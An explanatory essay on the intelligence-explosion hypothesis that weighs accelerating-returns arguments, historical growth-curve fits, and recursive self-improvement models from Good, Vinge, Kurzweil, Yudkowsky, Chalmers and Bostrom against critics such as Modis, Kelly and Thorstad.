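# Could accelerating technology produce a sudden explosion of machine intelligence from a single source?

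## What does the claim of an intelligence explosion say?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability far past the human level, driven by machines that improve machines. The idea is more than sixty years old, and people often call it the "technological singularity", a phrase that has gained several meanings. The popular version adds that technology as a whole is accelerating and that the explosion will begin in one place, such as a single program or laboratory.

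The mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He wanted a theory of the brain that could guide the building of such a machine, which he expected to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

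*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lists earlier texts by Alan Turing and by Good himself. Turing wrote in 1951 that he expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long, and Good had already described the mechanism in 1959.

Good's argument has gaps, despite his confident wording. His definition compares the machine with any one person, but designing a modern computer takes thousands of specialists, supported by laboratories and factories. A machine could therefore outperform every individual engineer and still be less capable than the profession as a whole. Good also doesn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. A machine that needed ten years to design a successor one percent better would satisfy his premises without causing an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical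 study from Oxford University, Ord (2026) finds that the passage also implicitly assumes the step repeats, so that a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. This process is commonly called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work as well as full automation, and cases where the gains soon dwindle.

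### The singularity as a horizon and as a steep curve

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that people would struggle to predict what would follow the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good described. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge compares the gap between machines and people to the one between people and animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speed would open a similar gap between themselves and people.

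Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, not all of them through AI alone: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He also distinguished speed from quality, calling a human-like mind that merely runs faster weakly superhuman. He doubted that superhuman intelligence was only a matter of speed, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand dog years might never arrive at a human insight.

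For the inventor Ray Kurzweil the word describes a stretch of a long trend. His thesis of accelerating returns holds that the products of an evolutionary process speed up its next stage, so that technology improves exponentially or faster. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), available as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, he calls the singularity "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". Growth rates stay finite throughout, he adds, and the break in history is one that unenhanced humans would perceive. Machine self-improvement has a place in this picture: Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who set about making themselves more intelligent again. But he expects people to merge with the technology, where Good expected it to leave them behind. (The chapter quotes Good's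 passage and drops the condition about docility.)

By 2007, people were conflating these ideas in public discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated them into three schools in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He wrote that each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim.

- Accelerating change, the school of Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can date future inventions with fair precision.
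- The event horizon, Vinge's school. The core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a superior mind would do one would need to be at least as intelligent.
- The intelligence explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away and produces minds far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits.

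The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone makes a forecast for 2099 by extending the historical curve of computer power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress should leave the old curve once machines do the research at machine speed. Yudkowsky takes a side in this dispute, but the conflict he describes is logical and does not depend on which school is right.

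Absolute unpredictability looks like the weakest of the strong claims. A poor chess player can predict with some confidence that a far better program will win, even without being able to predict its next move. Kurzweil does not hold the claim himself. In a later exchange, he compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, but maintained that people can still make meaningful statements about what lies beyond it.

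### Four links in one chain

The claim that accelerating technology will produce a sudden explosion of machine intelligence from a single source joins four statements:

1. Technology accelerates.
2. The acceleration extends to machine intelligence, so that machines reach human ability and pass it.
3. Once machines improve machines, the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.
4. The rise is sudden and starts in one place.

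Each claim can be false even if the others are true. Good's argument, for instance, doesn't depend on a historical trend. If progress in energy, transport and medicine stalled but one laboratory still built an ultraintelligent machine, his conclusion would be no more or less justified than before.

Vinge himself described how machine intelligence could fail to emerge from the general acceleration of technology. If engineers cannot automate the complicated work of designing each new generation of chips, hardware performance levels off. The result is very powerful computers on which nothing ever "wakes up". He wrote that this would look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress.

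The feedback can vary in strength, and it sustains itself only above a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission triggers on average more than one further fission. If each improvement to an AI system leads to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the process dies out after a total of about ten improvements, including the first. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and the rounds keep growing. AI could therefore contribute a great deal to AI research, and even multiply its pace, while the feedback stayed below the threshold.

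Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, raised a related doubt in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but still cannot make a mind more intelligent than its own. Some minds may be able to imagine a greater intelligence but not build one, and others may be able to build an equal but nothing substantially better. Kelly points out that it is an assumption that human minds can start a chain in which each mind builds a more intelligent one. Good's passage doesn't support this assumption, because it begins with the ultraintelligent machine already built.

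The last link combines two claims, one about speed and one about place. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one project or system outgrows the rest of the world combined, while in a distributed takeoff many advance together. A takeoff can be both fast and distributed. Vinge pictured one in which, if networks were widespread enough, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". A single project could also pull far ahead slowly, or through one human discovery without any feedback. The links still influence one another. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Even Yudkowsky, a leading advocate, treats place as a separate question, giving local and distributed explosions their own section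 in a later paper on the growth rates of an intelligence explosion.

### Four shapes of growth

"Accelerating" and "explosive" are loose words, and much of the disagreement depends on which growth curve a writer has in mind. If A is some measure of ability, then in linear growth A gains the same amount every year. In exponential growth the yearly gain is proportional to A, so the percentage rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth the gain rises faster than A does, for example with the square of A, so the percentage rate climbs. Logistic growth starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, in an S shape.

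The table is calculated from Ord's equations for these curves. Every quantity starts at 1 and at first grows by about 10 percent a year. The logistic curve levels off at 100.

| Shape | Gain per year | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Exponential | 0.1 × A | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | about 22,000 |
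| Hyperbolic | 0.1 × A² | 2 | 10 | 100 | none | none | none |
| Logistic | 0.1 × A × (1 − A/100) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 60 | 99.6 |

The hyperbola has no values after year 10 because it becomes infinite in that year. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25, so the whole endless series fits into 10 years. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that the doubling time has to keep shrinking and eventually go to zero. It also has to shrink quickly enough for the doublings to add up to a finite span, which isn't true of some curves that grow faster than every exponential. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola could still describe part of the growth well.

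An exponential never produces such a date. In the table it doubles every 6.9 years throughout. Its apparent takeoff depends on where the chart ends. On a chart that stops at year 50, the value 148 is at the top of a steep climb, but on one that runs to year 100, it is less than one percent of the way up, where the curve looks flat. Kelly made this objection to Kurzweil's claim that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve". In Kelly's words, "the singularity is always near", because from any point on an exponential, past growth looks gradual and future growth looks steep.

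Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that, mathematically, an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and the singularity is not a discrete event. He defended the idea with the example of the early internet. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, on the same curve but with far larger consequences. This is a fair reply, but since an exponential has no special date of its own, the forecast has to rest on a threshold outside the curve, such as the point at which machines match human researchers. The smoothness of the trend doesn't help locate that threshold.

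After nine years, the exponential and logistic rows differ by less than two percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. A long run of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence about whether growth has a ceiling, or how high it is.

An intelligence explosion could follow an exponential curve rather than a hyperbola. Ability that doubled every month would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, and most people would call that an explosion. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires the growth rate to keep rising while outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing hardware, stay fixed. Of the four shapes in the table, only the hyperbola has a rising growth rate.

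### What goes into an AI model

Whether AI can drive its own progress depends on what that progress requires. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. First, in pretraining, a program running on thousands of specialised chips gradually adjusts these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text and other data. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower tasks, often by rewarding correct answers, and add a harness, the software through which it uses tools. The result depends on four inputs. Training compute is the amount of calculation used. Algorithms are the methods that turn calculation into ability, and a better algorithm reaches the same ability with less compute, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Data is what the network learns from. Experiments are trial runs that show which new ideas work,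 and they use researchers' time and a share of the same chips.

AI could contribute to its own improvement through several feedback loops, which would run at different speeds. Ord's examples include AI that makes pretraining more efficient, fine-tunes its own weights (the adjustable numbers), rewrites its own harness, or designs better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* groups the loops into software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each cycle requires only training a new model, and Forethought expects it to be automated first. Chip production has the longest delays because increasing output requires building new factories.

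## Does the history of technology show accelerating growth?

The claim that technology accelerates rests on two bodies of evidence. Kurzweil assembled one from the dates of major inventions and the falling price of computing. The other consists of estimates of population and economic output over thousands of years.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes a feedback loop in which one stage of evolution speeds up the next. For example, once organisms stored their designs in DNA, evolution could try out changes faster, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. He also describes a second loop, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. He calls the result double exponential growth.

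Progress with a single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which flattens as engineers exhaust the method's potential. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm. When progress in one paradigm slows, engineers turn to another, which starts a new S-curve roughly where the old one ended. Over a long enough period, the chain of S-curves looks like one unbroken exponential.

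Kurzweil's best case is computing. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, his points curve upwards. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, extends the chart into the 2020s.

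The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get the faster growth in his chart, he multiplies V in the second equation by N, the total spending on computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially. (The solution he prints has the square of time in its exponent, which grows more slowly than a double exponential, but his equations do produce a double exponential.) In Kurzweil's model, then, the growth rate rises because people keep spending more. With spending fixed, better computers still help engineers build better computers, but the percentage growth rate stays constant.

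Kurzweil extends the argument from computing to technology as a whole. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The arithmetic is about right, since ten doublings multiply the pace by a thousand. But technological progress as a whole has no unit of measurement comparable to instructions per dollar in computing.

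Kurzweil measures progress in general by counting milestones. In a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* called "Countdown to Singularity", each dot is a major event, such as the origin of life or the invention of printing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic. The dots fall along a nearly straight line, from gaps of billions of years to gaps of a few years.

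### Modis's critique

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected many of the milestones for his own research before Kurzweil used them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges their weaknesses. He merged 302 events from fifteen lists into 28 clusters, and counts only twelve of the lists as independent. One list had no dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Kurzweil had presented the fifteen lists to answer the charge that he had picked the events himself. The lists spread the choice over more people, but those people all looked back from about the same time.

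People remember fewer remote events than recent ones, so a historian's list of milestones can seem to accelerate even if the real pace never changed. Modis mentions someone who told him to add Facebook to the list because it was as important as the internet, and he doubts that people in a thousand years will have heard of either.

A plot with two logarithmic scales can't separate the two explanations. On average, each milestone in Modis's table is a little under half as old as the one before it. The wheel and writing are 4,907 years old, Greek democracy 2,437, the decimal system 1,440, the Renaissance 539, the Industrial Revolution 223 and modern physics 100. Any list with this spacing gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, because the gap to the next event is always about half the event's age. A scholar in 1500 whose list thinned out at the same rate going back in time would have drawn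 the same line, with the gaps shrinking to nothing in 1500.

This problem largely doesn't affect the computing chart, since a machine's speed and price don't depend on how well people remember it. Modis's objection to this chart is that exponential trends in nature eventually turn out to be S-curves. He calculates that when an S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, it has fallen visibly behind the matching exponential, by about 15 percent. A trend that has just begun to bend can therefore still grow about sevenfold. His example is cumulative US oil production, which an exponential fits well from 1859 to 1951 and badly afterwards.

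Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve. But he argues that a growing technology differs from a population of rabbits that runs out of grass, because its main resource is the designs and tools that engineers have already made, and these increase as it grows. He expects the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain growth only after this century. Modis answers that chains of S-curves level off too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves add up to one larger S-curve.

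Both men need to know where the ceiling is, and Modis's own fits show how hard it is to find. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 flattens out during this century. One fitted to the years 0 to 2000 gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700, with an error he puts at up to 75 percent. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population before any later wave of growth, yet by 2024 about two thirds of all people were online. The sevenfold limit holds only once a trend has begun to bend, and before then the ceiling could be millions of times higher.

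Modis also used the milestones to make testable predictions. An exponential fit predicted the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change by about 2023. A logistic fit predicted the next one in 2033. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential fit had arrived. The infinite change did not happen either, but the missing milestones are open to dispute. A supporter of Kurzweil could nominate deep learning or the first widely used chatbots, and there is no agreed rule for rejecting them.

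### The doomsday equation

Population offers something more definite to count. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois used it for a famous extrapolation. Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might control its environment better, so that its growth rate would rise with its size. They fitted this assumption to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

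N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and it becomes infinite at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That decimal corresponds to the middle of November. The paper named Friday 13 November 2026, which is also von Foerster's birthday.

The typical error of the fit was about 7 percent. The date assumed that growth would continue as it had for two thousand years, and the paper used it to argue for birth control. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite. The formula held up well for a while. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the world's population was ahead of the formula's prediction.

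For 1 July 2026, four and a half months before doomsday, the formula gives about 480 billion people and a growth rate of about 270 percent a year. United Nations projections put the figures at 8.30 billion and 0.83 percent (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026), while the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a population of 8.2 billion. Growth began to slow soon after the paper appeared. The rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2 percent a year and was below 1 percent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

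So the curve failed well before its infinite point. But population growth did speed up for centuries, and that still needs an explanation.

### People, ideas and output

The economist Michael Kremer offered one in 1993. He found that over the last million years the growth rate of the population had been roughly proportional to its size. His explanation has two parts. More people have more ideas, and everyone who hears of an idea such as a better plough can use it, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. And while most people live close to subsistence, better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones, so population rises in step with technology. Combining the two gives

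dN/dt = cN²

which is the equation of a hyperbola. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more people went on to develop more advanced technology. There are only a handful of such regions, but the comparison supports the mechanism without relying on a curve fitted to a million years of guesses.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked at economic output because he considered it a better sign of the capacity to innovate. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, whose causes include AI safety. His series for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. A simple power-law curve fits the series very well, but it doesn't account for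 plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman therefore built a model in which random shocks push output up or down while the average growth rate can rise with the size of the economy.

When he fitted this model to the whole series, most of the actual history fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69.

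That tiny probability assumes that the equation is right. Roodman notes that his uncertainty range accounts for random shocks and imprecise parameters but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. His own test suggests that the structure is wrong. He fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked where the next value fell in the range of predictions. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than earlier history implied. Since 1990 the values have been low, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Roodman does not treat 2047 as a forecast. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

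### One curve or several episodes

The oldest data are weak. Roodman estimates output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying four million people by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Up to 1800, his output series is mostly population converted into dollars, so it adds little independent evidence to the work of von Foerster and Kremer. The population figures come from scattered sources such as Chinese and Roman censuses. Roodman quotes a joking admission by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates many researchers use, that they sometimes pulled numbers for early periods "out of the sky."

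A single curve may also be a poor fit for the whole of history. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record with current estimates and found different patterns of growth in different periods. Until about 3000 BCE, the population grew exponentially, taking roughly three thousand years to triple. Growth then accelerated gently until about 1700, when its pace quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Population followed a steep hyperbola for the next three centuries but has fallen below it since 2000. The curve he proposes instead peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. That already looks too low against the United Nations figure for 2026, although he cautions that he fitted the curve to slightly lower World Bank data.

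The date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite depends on what the analyst counts and where the data begin and end.

| Fit | Quantity | Data used | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, exponential version | Change per milestone | Big Bang to 2000 | about 2023 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | Year 0 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Yakovenko, early regime | Population | 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
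| Yakovenko, late regime | Population | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| Roodman | World output | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 (median) |

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years. But by Yakovenko's figures, someone who fitted the curve in 1700 would have been off by more than a thousand years.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different history in 2000, in which world output over two million years went through a sequence of growth modes, each exponential with its own constant rate. In his fit, output doubled roughly every 220,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they lived by farming, and about every 6 years in the industrial mode. Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. The real economy has grown more slowly than his industrial estimate, and by Roodman's figures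 its latest doubling took from 2000 to 2019. Hanson tentatively suggested that another mode might begin within a century and double output in days.

If growth follows a single hyperbola, it speeds up continuously, and past data imply a date when it would become infinite. If it comes in Hanson's modes, each new mode depends on a new way of making a living, and the old mode's growth curve gives little warning of it. Roodman's model fits the nineteenth century poorly, which favours separate modes. But two jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, are too few to predict when a third would come or how large it would be.

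### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also written for Open Philanthropy, points out that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the last 10,000. Those 150 years include the century in which Kurzweil's computing curve grew steeper, so one technology can evidently accelerate for a hundred years without making the leading economies as a whole accelerate too.

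Davidson uses the demographic transition, the shift to small families as societies grow richer, to explain why growth accelerated for so long and then became steady. In Kremer's account, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. Once families in richer countries began to have fewer children, extra output raised living standards rather than the number of people who might have ideas. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by a colleague of Roodman's, adds that new ideas become harder to find, so even a constant growth rate requires an exponentially growing population. This would explain why growth at the frontier has not sped up since about 1880.

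The slowdown may not be permanent. Roodman observes that growth has slowed before and each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. His observation is fair, but it does little to show whether growth will speed up again.

Kremer's mechanism is the part of this history most relevant to machines. Growth sped up while societies used additional output to support more people to think of ideas, and it stopped speeding up when they no longer did. If computers could do the work of researchers, a society could again use its output to add researchers, by building more computers and running more AI on them, without waiting for children to grow up. Whether this would restart the acceleration depends on how well machines do research and how quickly ideas become harder to find. None of the fitted curves includes either quantity, so a date such as 2047 is not a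 forecast of when capable AI will arrive.

The curves also don't show where growth happened, because they add up the population or output of the entire world. Farming began independently in several regions, while the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and spread from there. Both appear only as a rise in the world total.

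## Why might a machine that improves machines do more than continue a trend?

Extending a trend into the future assumes that whatever produced it stays much the same. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Kurzweil about a chart on which computing power kept growing at its historical pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. He asked why such machines wouldn't change the pace. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that improving chips might get harder at the same rate as their designers got better.

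Yudkowsky argues that chips improve because engineers think about them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, and programs running on those chips then replace the engineers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9 months, then 4.5, and the whole series adds up to 36 months. He doesn't believe the exact figure, since physical limits would intervene. But for the old trend to continue unchanged, chips would have to become harder to improve just when machines took over the research, and by just enough to cancel the machines' advantage in speed.

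### From human-level machines to far better ones

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's passage into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

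1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion doesn't require a sudden jump. He also makes an exception for "defeaters", which stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision not to build the next machine.

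He gives two arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't improve the process to have cleverer children. Simulating a brain more accurately also stops helping once the copy is good enough. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Machine learning produced today's leading models, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

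The third premise restates Good's argument as a chain. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, it can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than anything its maker could design. After 49 such steps, intelligence has increased more than a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

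Chalmers says that the most promising way to resist his argument is to deny the proportionality thesis. A gain of 10 percent might lead to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, for a total gain of no more than about 21 percent. But if each gain were 95 percent as large as the one before, intelligence would level off at about seven times its starting value. Returns diminish in both cases, but only the first is clearly a failure to take off. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

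The argument also requires a way to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, a series of 10 percent gains becomes a series of equal steps, and "proportionate" gains mean something different. Chalmers therefore gives a second version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires that machines can use one ability, such as programming, to produce machines with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it. He considers it an open question how closely such abilities are linked.

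His direct evidence for proportionality is brief. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the Vanderbilt philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Thorstad is right that the example can't support a long chain of equal gains, because at best it shows that one step can be large.

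### What each round of improvement returns

An AI system could use its thinking to obtain more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, which would let it think more or better. The return on cognitive reinvestment, as Yudkowsky calls it, is how much additional thinking the system gets for the thinking it uses this way. In his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this return corresponds to k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

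The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, just above the threshold of 1. Its neutron count took two minutes to double because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a takeoff would likewise depend on both the size of the return and the generation time, which is the length of one round of improvement.

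Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so the return grows only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work return about 7 units, then reinvesting those 7 raises the return by a tenth of one percent.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially. Machines would join it and gradually raise its growth rate, a view that Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson.
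- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short. People have reinvested their discoveries in farms, schools and computers, but never in larger brains or faster neurons. A machine could reinvest in its own equivalents, so it should grow much faster than human societies have.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed a similar idea as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

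Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a team working at a constant rate doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months. The same effort then adds more units each year, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the system now starts contributing its own effort in proportion to its intelligence, total effort grows while the effort needed for each unit keeps falling. In Thorstad's account of Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

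This result depends on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. If it stayed constant, growth would be exponential, and if it rose in step with intelligence, growth would be linear. Bostrom based the assumption loosely on Moore's law. Thorstad replies that Bostrom misread the history, because chip research effort was not constant. By 2014, keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort as it had in 1971. Doubling the number of transistors also doesn't double a computer's intelligence.

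Bostrom gave five other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might simplify a simulated brain, give an AI system more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds all three plausible but sees no reason to expect more than a limited gain from any of them. Bostrom also suggested that a single missing insight might unlock superintelligence, or that a system's general reasoning might become good enough to improve itself. Thorstad answers that these two merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. Developers have since made models much more capable by training them on enormous collections of text, but this alone did not produce superintelligence.

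### Brains, speed and copies

Supporters of the argument most often point to human evolution. Yudkowsky notes that humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is involved in planning. The practical difference is far greater than that, since only humans build rockets. Evolution also did not take exponentially longer for each advance, as he argues it would have if better minds required exponentially more effort. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

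He admits that this is oversimplified, since *Homo erectus* may have its own name only because it lived a convenient distance in the past. The evidence also falls short of establishing the proportionality thesis, because early humans didn't design better brains. Natural selection improved them, and it didn't get better at doing so as brains grew. The record suggests that modest changes to a mind can have large effects in the world, but it doesn't show how much better such a mind would be at designing its successor.

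Part of the human advantage also comes from culture. François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued this in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, he wrote, would have grown up without reading or writing and with little available knowledge. People then had much the same brains as people today, so the brain alone can't account for everything that has happened since.

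A machine might also think much faster than a person. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky estimates that thinking a million times faster than a brain is physically possible. At that speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death would pass in about 21 hours. The speedup applies only to thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world.

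Software is also easy to copy, and a copied program keeps everything the original learned, whereas every newborn has to start from scratch. Good's definition left open whether a machine could outdo a whole profession. Yudkowsky addresses this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by arguing that people combine their abilities badly. His example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Computers could exchange information much faster than people can by talking. But one chess game is weak evidence about engineering, where thousands of specialists can work on separate parts.

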